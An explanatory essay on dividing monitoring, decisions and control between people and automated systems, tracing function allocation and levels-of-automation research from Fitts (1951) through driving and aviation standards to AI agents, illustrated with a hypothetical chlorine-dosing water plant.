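# Dividing monitoring, decisions and control between people and automated systems

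## What dividing work between people and automation means

Function allocation means deciding, when designing a system, which parts of a job a person does, which a machine does, and which they do together. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have examined it since 1951, first in air traffic control and later in nuclear power, driving and robotics. Organisations now make the same decisions when they give work to an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model and tools to take a series of actions toward a goal.

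A hypothetical water-treatment plant draws from a river and supplies a town. Before the water leaves, the plant adds chlorine to kill germs. Too little chlorine leaves the water unsafe, and too much makes it unpleasant and, at higher doses, harmful. The right dose keeps changing because rain washes organic matter into the river, and that matter uses up chlorine. The plant aims for 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre in the outgoing water.

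For years, the operator on shift read the chlorine analyser at the plant's outlet once an hour, considered the weather, decided whether the dose needed changing and adjusted the pump by hand. Then the plant bought software that reads the analyser every minute and recommends a dose. The operator could follow or ignore the recommendation and still set the pump by hand. A year later, the managers connected the software to the pump. The software now reads the analyser, calculates the dose and adjusts the pump, while the operator monitors it along with a dozen other things on the screen and can switch the pump back to manual.

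A function is a piece of a job that a designer can assign separately, such as dosing chlorine, detecting a blocked filter or closing the intake valve. Each function contains three roles. Monitoring means sensing and interpreting the current state, choosing means generating and selecting options, and control means carrying out the chosen action.

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Choosing | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
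| By hand | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Software advises | Software and operator | Software proposes, operator selects | Operator |
| Software acts | Software watches the water, operator watches the software | Software | Software, unless the operator switches to manual |

The first arrangement had no software to monitor. Connecting software to the pump took one task away from the operator, but the operator now has to judge whether a program is dosing well, which requires different knowledge. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) make the general point in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

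### Where the ideas come from

The subject's usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report that ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote for the US Air Navigation Development Board. They asked what men should do and what machines should do, sketched four possible systems, from fully automatic to mainly human, and listed what men and machines each did better, though they admitted that some of their answers were little more than informed opinion. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, treated the choice between person and machine as a matter of degree, with ten levels of automation from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. A level of automation is how much of one function the machine does without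 a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens then separated the stages that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. The plant's advisory software, for instance, automates the early stages heavily and the last one not at all. Researchers now write similar scales for AI agents, often called "autonomy levels", and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, have brought the older scale into the debate about governing AI.

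### Supervisory control, and sharing or trading a task

Sheridan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on undersea teleoperators, vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Under direct control, the operator's signals go straight to the arm and the sensor readings come straight back. This works well over a fast, clear link, but much less well when the seabed is murky and the connection drops out.

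*Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) describes the alternative, supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in 1967 for deep space, where signals arrive late. A person supervises a computer as they would supervise human subordinates. A supervisor plans the work, teaches subordinates how to do it, monitors them, corrects them when they fall short and otherwise trusts them to get on with it. The computer, at the far end, reads the arm's sensors, controls the details of its movement and sends back only what the person needs to supervise it.

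One of the group's programs took a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut and recorded the position. The computer then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on its thread, and the arm went back for another turn. Otherwise, a second routine put the nut in a box. Brooks and Sheridan compared control methods on this and other jobs, including fetching tools, operating a valve and digging. They concluded that even with good visibility and no delay, supervisory control could improve on every form of manual control except one, in which the arm copied the movements of a replica in the operator's hands and let the operator feel the forces it met.

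The third arrangement at the water plant is supervisory control too. The operator sets the target of 0.8, and the software runs a control loop in which it measures the chlorine, compares the reading with the target, adjusts the pump and measures again.

A person and a computer can share control of a task like this or trade it. They share control when both work on the task at once. Brooks and Sheridan imagine an arm carrying a liquid, where the computer keeps the hand level to prevent spills while the operator steers it from place to place. They trade control when one hands the whole task to the other, as when the computer briefly runs a stored routine, or when either takes over in an emergency. At the plant, the software and the operator would share control if the software set a basic dose and the operator added a correction, while the switch to manual is an example of trading control.

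Sharing keeps the person busy with the task, whereas trading lets the person leave it, which is often why an organisation wants to trade. The problem with trading arises when control changes hands. In the MIT system, the operator's control arm and the remote arm could be in different positions when the operator took over, and the two had to be realigned before work could continue. Similarly, a person's understanding of a process can differ from its actual state when they take over.

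### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

An operator who takes back control of the chlorine from the software needs situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of a process, what it means and what will happen next. Here that might be knowing that the reading is 0.6, that last night's storm caused it, and that the chlorine will keep falling until the river clears. An operator who has been adjusting the pump all night knows this from doing the work. This knowledge takes time to build. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

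A person is out of the loop when they have lost situation awareness or skill because a machine has been doing the work. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of the phrase in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, in which a computer could direct the planes without the controller. The phrase took on its negative sense over the next decade, as research found that pilots outside the manual control loop were slower to notice changes in how the system responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had stayed in it.

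Researchers have never agreed on what "out of the loop" means. Merat and her fifteen co-authors, from universities, carmakers and public agencies, found that they disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was. Some researchers count drivers as out of the loop once they stop steering and braking, others only when they stop watching the road. The group's own definitions combine the two, so whether a driver is in, on or out of the loop depends on both physical control and monitoring.

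Writers on weapons and AI policy usually mean whether the machine needs human permission to act. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the common military definitions. With a human in the loop, a robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it.

Even in this sense, the terms are imprecise. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military ethics and AI, warns that "the loop" can be anything from high-level strategy to a split-second operation, so a claim that a human is in the loop is ambiguous unless it specifies which loop. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver's role differs for each function of the car. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

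Baum and Laux's remedy is a good causal test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If a decision comes out anyway but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. The first arrangement is consent, in which the machine waits for approval, and the second is veto, in which it acts unless a person objects in time. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two, whereas the older scales place them at neighbouring levels, as if veto were just slightly more automated.

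The test doesn't measure attention. An operator who clicks "approve" forty times an hour without reading is still a gate, and therefore in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but is out of the loop in the sense that worries human factors researchers. Baum and Laux accept that, besides the right position, the person needs information, ability and authority. In *The End of the Loop*, an article on military AI, DiNapoli (2026) would drop the loop vocabulary. He thinks it helped with simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones, where finding a place for a human in or on the loop mostly reassures us that somebody is accountable.

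Authority, the power to perform or stop a function, is also separate from responsibility, which is being answerable for the result. If the plant's managers lock operators out of the pump settings after one makes a mistake, then discipline the next operator when badly dosed water reaches the town, that operator has responsibility without authority. A contractor who can change the software's target from another city but answers to nobody at the plant has authority without responsibility.

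### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

An operator can hold both and still be unable to do the job. Bainbridge's 1983 paper explains how this happens. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Automation takes away the easy parts of the work and can make the difficult parts harder.

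When a process is automated, people usually still have to check that the automation works and take over when it does not. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one sends it swinging around the target. Bainbridge argues that a skilled operator who only monitors for long enough may become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Takeovers tend to happen when something has gone wrong with the process, so operators need more skill than usual at a time when they have less of it. The first people to supervise automated plants had at least run such plants by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

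Monitoring also involves an irony, since the plant asks the operator to check software it installed because the software doses better than the operator. If designers can fully specify the rules, a computer applies them faster, and to more variables, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it. Suppose the chlorine pump is wearing out and delivers slightly less each week. The software raises the pump speed, and the reading stays at 0.8 for months. Then the pump reaches full speed, the chlorine starts to drop, and an operator who has not adjusted the pump in months has to work out why. Someone turning it up by hand every few days would probably have noticed the wear. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual control changes like these, and to fail obviously.

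Much of this is reasoning from other people's findings. The process-control studies that Bainbridge cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show that skill matters but not how fast it fades. The studies she cites of computer assistance had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

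Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the system shut itself down, which removes much of the difficulty. The difficulty remains when someone has to stabilise the process, as with an aircraft in the air. The invented plant falls between these cases, because its storage tanks can supply the town for a few hours but not for a week.

Later reviewers have found the problem still unsolved. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012), Baxter and colleagues judged that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Barry Strauch titled his 2017 review *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

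Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. The expense is hard to justify to a manager whose system hardly ever fails, but she pointed out that, ironically, the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training. By that reasoning, because the chlorine software has run for eleven months without help, the operators should go back to controlling the pump by hand for an hour a week.

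## Listing the functions to be assigned

Before anyone can decide whether an operator or a program should handle the chlorine, someone has to list what that job involves. Regulators want this list early. The human factors review model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts the analysis and allocation of functions before task analysis, staffing, the design of screens and controls, procedures and training.

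The list starts from the plant's goals, not its equipment. In Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan* (2014), which the company prepared for an NRC licensing review of a new reactor, engineers start with two goals, safety and power production, and define the high-level functions that each goal requires. For each function they identify "success paths", the arrangements of equipment that can perform it. They then assign the actions on each path to a person, a machine or both.

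The water plant also has two goals, to make the water safe and to keep the town supplied. Someone who listed functions by walking round the equipment would include reading the analyser and running the pump, but might well miss the decision to stop sending water out when no dose is good enough, which puts safety ahead of supply.

### From the goal to a list

The further details of the example given here are invented. Water comes in through an intake valve and passes through filters. The pump then adds chlorine, and the water spends half an hour in a contact tank. From there it flows past the analyser and through an outlet valve to the storage tanks. A change of dose therefore takes half an hour to show in the reading. The managers have set a maximum dose for the software, and the plant must not send out water with less than 0.4 milligrams of chlorine per litre.

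A designer can break down the job of keeping chlorine on target by asking what a person or machine must sense, interpret, choose, do and verify. This gives seven functions: reading the chlorine level, detecting an abnormal value, diagnosing its cause, listing the options, picking a dose, adjusting the pump, and verifying that the outgoing water now has enough chlorine.

The wording of each function should not specify whether a person or an automated system will perform it. "Detect an abnormal value" could describe the work of a person or an alarm, but "look at the screen" describes only what a person does. A 2024 Idaho National Laboratory report on upgrading nuclear control rooms describes a method from human-robot interaction research in which analysts likewise write out the tasks regardless of who will perform them.

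Under the NRC criteria that Mitsubishi followed, engineers keep splitting functions until they reach a requirement for specific equipment, software or human action. By then the performer is more or less decided, so a designer who wants to keep that choice open should stop sooner, at the smallest piece that could sensibly go to a different performer from its neighbours. Detecting an abnormal value and diagnosing it are separate functions because an alarm could do the first and a chemist the second. Gripping the pump's dial and turning it belong to one function because it would not be sensible to give them to different performers.

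A list written with only normal conditions in mind will also be too short. The Idaho report describes templates that match each function to the situations in which it occurs. At the water plant, the designer might consider a dry week, a storm, a power cut and a morning when a technician has the analyser open for cleaning. The designer would list closing the outlet valve only because of the storm.

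### Stages, steps and roles

Designers can check their own list against a standard one from research. The most widely used, by Parasuraman and colleagues, has four stages. At the water plant, information acquisition is taking the analyser's readings, and information analysis is working out that chlorine is falling and will reach the legal minimum by dawn. Decision and action selection is picking a new dose, and action implementation is moving the pump. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, so they need to choose a level for each one.

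Roboticists often divide a robot's work into three steps, which are sensing its surroundings, planning and acting. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) point out in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* that robots vary widely in how much they do alone, from teleoperation to full autonomy. Thomas Sheridan's definition of automation, which the Idaho report adopts, has similar steps. Sensors measure the environment, computers process the data and make decisions, and motors or other devices act. Sheridan also counts passing processed information to a person, as an alarm does, as an action.

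Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, built a scale of ten levels on four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it.

| Role | Four stages | Sense, plan, act | Endsley and Kaber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Information acquisition, information analysis | Sense | Monitoring displays |
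| Choosing | Decision and action selection | Plan | Generating options, selecting an option |
| Control | Action implementation | Act | Implementing |

In practice the columns line up less neatly than this, mostly because the schemes place interpretation differently. Sheridan's version puts processing data and making decisions in one step, so it groups diagnosing the low chlorine with choosing a dose. In the three roles, diagnosis is part of monitoring. A designer who thinks in three steps and automates "planning" may assign the diagnosis to the software without having considered it.

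Endsley and Kaber do not treat interpretation as a separate function, but they divide choosing into generating options and selecting one, and their experiment gives some reason to do so. Thirty people worked on one simulated control task at various levels of automation. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the selection lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. This is not much evidence, but it is enough to justify separate rows for listing options and choosing a dose.

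### Functions that the standard lists miss

All of these lists end with the action, and none has a separate entry for verifying the result. In a control loop, the next reading will show the effect of the action only if the analyser is accurate. If the analyser drifts and reads 0.8 when the water contains 0.5, the software will hold the reading at 0.8 and every check against the analyser will pass. The NRC criteria guard against this kind of mistake by separating the signs that a function is operating, such as a flow reading, from the signs that it is achieving its purpose, such as the water level in a reactor vessel returning to normal. At the water plant, the pump's speed shows only that dosing is happening. Verifying that it is working requires a separate measurement of the chlorine in the water, such as a hand test on a sample.

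Another function missing from the list is monitoring the automation. Someone has to notice if the software stops receiving readings, the pump slips back to manual, or the dose reaches its maximum. In a storm, for example, the river might use up chlorine faster than the maximum dose can replace it, so that the reading falls from 0.8 by 0.1 an hour. The alarm would sound at 0.6, two hours after the dose reached its maximum, and the reading would hit 0.4 two hours later. Any remedy takes half an hour to affect the reading, so the operator would have 90 minutes to act after the alarm. An operator who noticed when the dose reached its maximum would have three and a half hours.

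Mitsubishi's engineers leave the actions needed to supervise automation to a later, more detailed task analysis. Their allocation also leaves out backup actions for when the preferred equipment fails, because the plant design makes those manual. That is tolerable when a later analysis covers them, as Mitsubishi's does. If there were only one list, the backup actions would fall to the operator by default. Critics of function allocation call this the leftover problem, and it is close to what Bainbridge described as an arbitrary collection of tasks.

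The division itself also creates work, which Parasuraman and colleagues call new coordination demands. When the technician opens the analyser for cleaning, someone must tell the software to ignore the readings, or it will dose the town's water based on whatever the sensor measures on the bench. Nobody had to do this before dosing was automated, because the operator could see the technician at work. Other such jobs include recording what the software did overnight, telling the next shift that a target has changed, and finding the right procedure when an alarm sounds. Nuclear plants automate some of these jobs too. The Idaho report has separate categories for automation that manages the operator's screens and automation that handles records and messages.

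### The allocation table for the plant

Once the functions are listed, the designer can set out who does what. The Idaho National Laboratory researchers point out that much of the official guidance assumes a new plant, whereas an upgrade starts with existing functions and changes how people and equipment manage them. In one method they summarise, from Waterson, Gray and Clegg (2002), designers therefore record the present arrangement as a baseline before comparing alternatives. The researchers also recommend putting the most effort into high-risk functions that need timely action. At the water plant, for example, that means putting more effort into chlorine dosing than into ordering chlorine.

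The table below describes the night of the storm under the plant's current arrangement, in which the software controls the pump. Time is measured from when the reading reaches 0.6.

| Function | Performer now | Who may override | Who is answerable | Information needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chlorine sensor | Software | Operator, with a hand test | Technician | When the analyser was last cleaned and calibrated | 1 minute per reading |
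| Detect an abnormal value | Software, by alarm | Operator, who can silence it | Operator | Target, alarm limit, whether the analyser is in service | 10 minutes |
| Diagnose the cause | Operator | Plant manager | Operator | River condition, weather, filter state, pump speed | 40 minutes |
| List the options | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Maximum dose, tank levels, time until the river clears | 10 minutes |
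| Choose a dose | Software, up to the maximum | Operator, by switching to manual | Unclear: operator or plant manager | Diagnosis, options, target | 10 minutes |
| Move the pump | Software | Operator, by switching to manual | Operator | Actual pump speed | 5 minutes |
| Verify the result | Software, from the same analyser | Nobody | Nobody | Hand test of the outgoing water | 15 minutes, starting half an hour after the pump moves |

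The times from detection to moving the pump add up to 75 minutes, which leaves 15 of the 90 to spare. If the operator uses all 75, the effect of the new dose will show at minute 105, and the reading will reach 0.4 at minute 120. In the 15 minutes between, someone must verify the dose by testing the water and, if it hasn't worked, close the outlet valve. The list has no row for closing the valve, so the plant needs to add one.

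The row for listing options is the most worrying. The software's only options are pump speeds. A person might think of slowing the flow through the plant, so that the same amount of chlorine treats less water, or of closing the outlet valve and supplying the town from the storage tanks while the river clears. Nobody is assigned to suggest such options, and they can't be chosen unless someone raises them.

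The columns for override and answerability reveal gaps that a plain list of tasks would hide. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing work to AI agents, that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), labels such as planner, critic or coder in teams of AI agents that do scientific work describe what each agent should do but may leave open who has the right to decide. At the water plant, everybody could agree that the software is "the doser" but, if something went wrong overnight, disagree about whether the operator or the manager who set the maximum was answerable for the dose.

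An AI agent may also write the list of functions. *Human Tool* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an AI system splits a task into smaller and smaller pieces and decides whether it or a person should do each one. It calls on a person when the work needs human abilities, when the person has information it lacks, or when safety, privacy or ethics requires someone to authorise the step. This could save a good deal of planning, but an operator who never sees the list cannot point out that verification is missing. Listing the functions is therefore itself a function that needs an override and an answerable person.

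The Idaho researchers found few publicly available real-world cases of function allocation to copy from, even for nuclear power, where the methods are most developed.

### Rows that are too big or too small

A common mistake is to give the operator a single row called "supervise the system", which can cover several different tasks. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, mention that an operator outside the control loop may have to decide whether to intervene, detect a critical event, and accept or reject what a computer does. At the water plant, the operator would decide whether to switch the pump to manual, notice that the dose has reached its maximum, and approve or refuse a higher maximum.

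Each function needs different information. To notice that the chlorine dose has reached its maximum, the operator needs only the current dose and the limit, but has to look regularly. Deciding whether to take over requires a diagnosis. Approving a higher maximum requires knowing how much chlorine is harmful, and the operator may not have the authority to do it. If one row covers all three functions, the entry under "information needed" becomes "everything" and the entry under "time available" becomes "always", which are too vague to help anyone design a screen or plan a shift. Either entry is a good sign that a row needs splitting.

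Functions can also be split too finely. Tomašev and colleagues would split any work whose result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify until the available checks can handle each piece. But each handover adds "delegation overhead", the extra work of negotiating, specifying and checking it. They therefore propose a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable work of little consequence should skip this whole process. These are proposals, not experimental results, and the paper gives no figure for the floor.

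A rough calculation can show how finely to divide the functions in a particular job. Suppose managers divide "choose a dose" into three functions: the software calculates the dose, the operator checks it against the weather forecast, and the technician confirms that the pump can deliver it. The dose then changes hands three times, and each handoff takes three minutes because somebody has to break off from other work, read the figure and reply. In a storm, the software may calculate a new dose every ten minutes. Each calculation takes less than a second, but the handoffs would take up nine of those ten minutes.

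Checking each dose adds little here, because the managers are worried about doses outside the safe range. The operator and the technician could instead agree on the range at the start of the shift and let the software choose doses within it. Over an eight-hour storm, that replaces 48 rounds of checking with one.

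## Choosing a level of automation for each function

The software could choose any dose within an agreed range, suggest a dose and wait for an answer, or announce a dose and go ahead unless the operator objects. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels put arrangements like these in order. Sheridan writes in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed the scale to counter the notion, common at the time, that a system was either automated or not.

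The table paraphrases the version of the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000 and applies it to the chlorine dose.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's part | At the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Chooses and acts | Operator works out the dose and sets the pump |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts | Software lists every dose the pump can deliver |
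| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Chooses and acts | Software offers three doses |
| 4 | Recommends one | Chooses and acts | Software recommends one dose |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Consents | Dose changes when the operator presses "approve" |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person objects | May veto | Dose changes in five minutes unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Learns afterwards | Every change appears on the operator's screen |
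| 8 | Acts, and tells the person on request | Learns by asking | Changes go into a log that the operator can open |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its own rules call for it | May never learn | Screen shows only the changes that the software classes as important |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | None | No report and no manual switch |

Up to level 4 the person chooses, and the levels differ only in how much help the person gets. At level 5 the computer chooses but acts only if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same thing to the pump, and the levels differ only in how much the operator knows about it.

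The steps between levels therefore differ greatly in their effect. Going from level 3 to level 4 shortens a list, while going from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens to the town's water while the operator is on the phone. Baum and Laux draw their line between a gate and a switch at the step from level 5 to level 6.

According to Kaber and Endsley, Sheridan and Verplank built the scale from five verbs ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells"), assigning each to the person or the computer. None of these verbs covers watching the process or verifying the result, so the scale suits decisions and control better than monitoring.

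The plant's advisory software was at level 4. The present software is at level 7, because the operator sees each new dose only after the pump has moved. The operator can switch to manual to stop the next dose, but not the one just set. If a redesign moved the dose from the main screen to a page three clicks away, dosing would in practice rise to level 8, even if the software that controls the pump stayed the same.

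### Ten levels across four functions

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber define ten levels differently, by assigning each of four functions to the person, the computer or both. The last column below counts the functions that the person and computer share.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing | Shared |
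|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human | 0 |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both | 2 |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer | 1 |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both | 3 |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer | 2 |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer | 3 |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer | 1 |
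| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer | 2 |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer | 1 |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | 0 |

A designer who starts with a manual job and adds automation should expect more joint work between people and the machine before there is less of it. The number of functions they share is zero at both ends of the scale and reaches three at shared control and blended decision making. It averages 1 for levels 1 to 3, about 2.7 for levels 4 to 6, and 1 again for levels 7 to 10. From level 6 upwards it falls, though unevenly.

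I would not lean on the exact numbers, though, since they describe how two researchers defined their levels.

A shared cell might mean a glance at a screen or an hour of discussion. Unshared cells can need coordination too. In the rigid system, the person and the computer share only the monitoring, but the work still changes hands twice, because the computer offers a limited set of options, the person must pick one, and the computer carries it out.

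The ten levels also leave out most of the possible combinations. With four functions and three possible performers for each, there are 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). For example, the table has no level at which a computer monitors alone and a person does everything else, which is roughly how a smoke alarm works.

### The driving levels as an allocation table

The best-known levels of automation are those for cars, which the engineering standards body SAE International defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. For each level, the standard allocates three functions between the driver and the system: sustained control of steering and speed, watching the road and responding to it, and fallback, which means bringing the car to a safe state when the automation cannot continue. It also distinguishes systems that work everywhere from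 those that work only under set conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
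| 4. High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At SAE Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed. At Level 3 it also watches the road, and at Level 4 it also provides the fallback. Level 5 only removes the limits on where the system can drive. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

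That guide also attaches popular labels, from "hands on" at Level 1 through "hands off" and "eyes off" to "mind off" at Level 4. These labels are memorable but misleading, because J3016 does not classify cars by where the driver's hands are. China, for instance, prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3 (S&P Global, *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving*, 2026).

Legal liability also shifts from the driver at Level 2 to the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is active. Partly for this reason, carmakers have been selling "Level 2+" systems (a label not in J3016), which may steer and change lanes hands-free but require the driver to watch the road. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 2026 update of its 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with its S-Class and EQS. Besides liability, there are the problems of price and limited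 use, since the German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. A Level 3 driver must also be ready to take back control, which creates its own difficulties.

The levels in J3016 describe sustained driving, so they leave out systems that only warn the driver or step in briefly, such as automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian can therefore be at Level 0, and a buyer who reads the levels as a safety ranking will be misled.

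The April 2021 edition appears to be the latest. Its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has been listed as due for revision since June 2023. The 2021 edition added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving", which the chair of the SAE committee counted among its more important changes in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Remote assistance means that a person elsewhere advises a driverless car that has met a situation it cannot handle, but the car still does the driving, whereas in remote driving the person drives.

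Remote assistants do not appear in the allocation table, but companies have to hire and train them. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on training, qualifying and reassessing assistants who support Level 4 and 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2026). It includes advice on their screens and well-being. The assumption that more automation means less human collaboration also fails here because some of the collaboration has moved from the driver's seat to an office.

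Governments use the levels in J3016 to decide which rules apply, although J3016 imposes no requirements. From July 2027, Level 3 and 4 systems in China must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

### The European aviation levels

The 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and aviation equipment, sorts AI into three levels, each with two parts. Level 1 is assistance, in which the AI helps a person gather and interpret information (1A) or choose what to do (1B). Level 2 is teaming, divided into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). Level 3 is advanced automation, which either has a person supervising who can override it (3A) or runs without supervision (3B).

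Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not distinguish cooperation from collaboration, the two kinds of Level 2. In cooperation, the AI works toward the person's goal under a division of tasks that the designers fixed in advance, and the person keeps full authority. In collaboration, the person and the AI pursue a shared goal, need a shared understanding of the situation, and can change who does what as they go. The plant's software cooperates with the operator. It would be collaborating if, halfway through a storm, it proposed that the operator take over dosing while it managed the storage tanks. Either arrangement could be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since the software might ask for approval in both.

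### Five roles for the users of AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user. The paper separates autonomy from capability, because a very capable agent might still have to consult its user before every step. It also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

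The five levels are five roles for the user. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level to show that the level is a design choice. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Role | What the user does | What the user needs to know | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and does the research, calling on the agent for search terms or summaries | How to do the whole job | The agent acts only when asked or approved |
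| 2. Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides the tasks and works alongside the agent | What the agent does well and badly, and how far it has got | Edit its work or take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Answers questions and gives preferences and direction | The subject, well enough to judge a plan and its sources | Comment, pause the agent or ask it to redo a step |
| 4. Approver | Supplies what the agent lacks, such as a password, and decides on risky actions | What the action will do and what could go wrong | Approve or refuse |
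| 5. Observer | Reads a record of what the agent does | What normal activity looks like | Stop the agent in an emergency |

A user acting as a collaborator learns that the agent cannot get past a paywall and decides to skip the article. A user acting as a consultant might ask the agent to leave out the quantitative analysis until they have seen the research questions. The agent then regenerates its plan, but the user may be unable to edit it directly.

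Feng and colleagues place the most frequent and richest communication at the collaborator level, the second lowest. This matches the peak in Endsley and Kaber's table, but both follow from definitions, not measurements.

The user's workload falls as their role moves from operator to observer, but each decision still requires as much knowledge. An approver who took no part in the planning has to judge an action without knowing the background. A consultant can only send messages, so if the agent breaks down, they can't take the controls and finish the job. At the water plant, that would mean removing the manual switch and letting the operator write to the software instead.

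The roles also don't correspond neatly to levels on Sheridan and Verplank's older scale. An agent whose user is an approver is at level 5 for the risky actions and at level 7 or above for everything between them. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) makes autonomy depend on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same agent can have different levels in different situations. It covers whether the agent may carry out a task, break it into smaller ones, start new ones, or change how the team works. The last two are useful additions because Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly applies to decisions that have already been identified.

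Their attempt to match their five levels to the older ten is less convincing. Their "delegated executor" covers levels 5 and 6, so it combines systems that need a person's consent to act with systems that act unless a person vetoes. Their highest level covers 8 to 10 and relies on human oversight, but at level 10 the person can't intervene, and at level 9 the person may not know that anything has happened. They illustrate the scheme on one existing tool for writing software requirements and do not test it with users.

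### The dispute over level scales

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on whether levels of automation are worth keeping. David Kaber, who co-wrote the ten-level table, opened the issue. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the criticisms he listed included that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. He still wanted to keep levels and describe them in finer detail.

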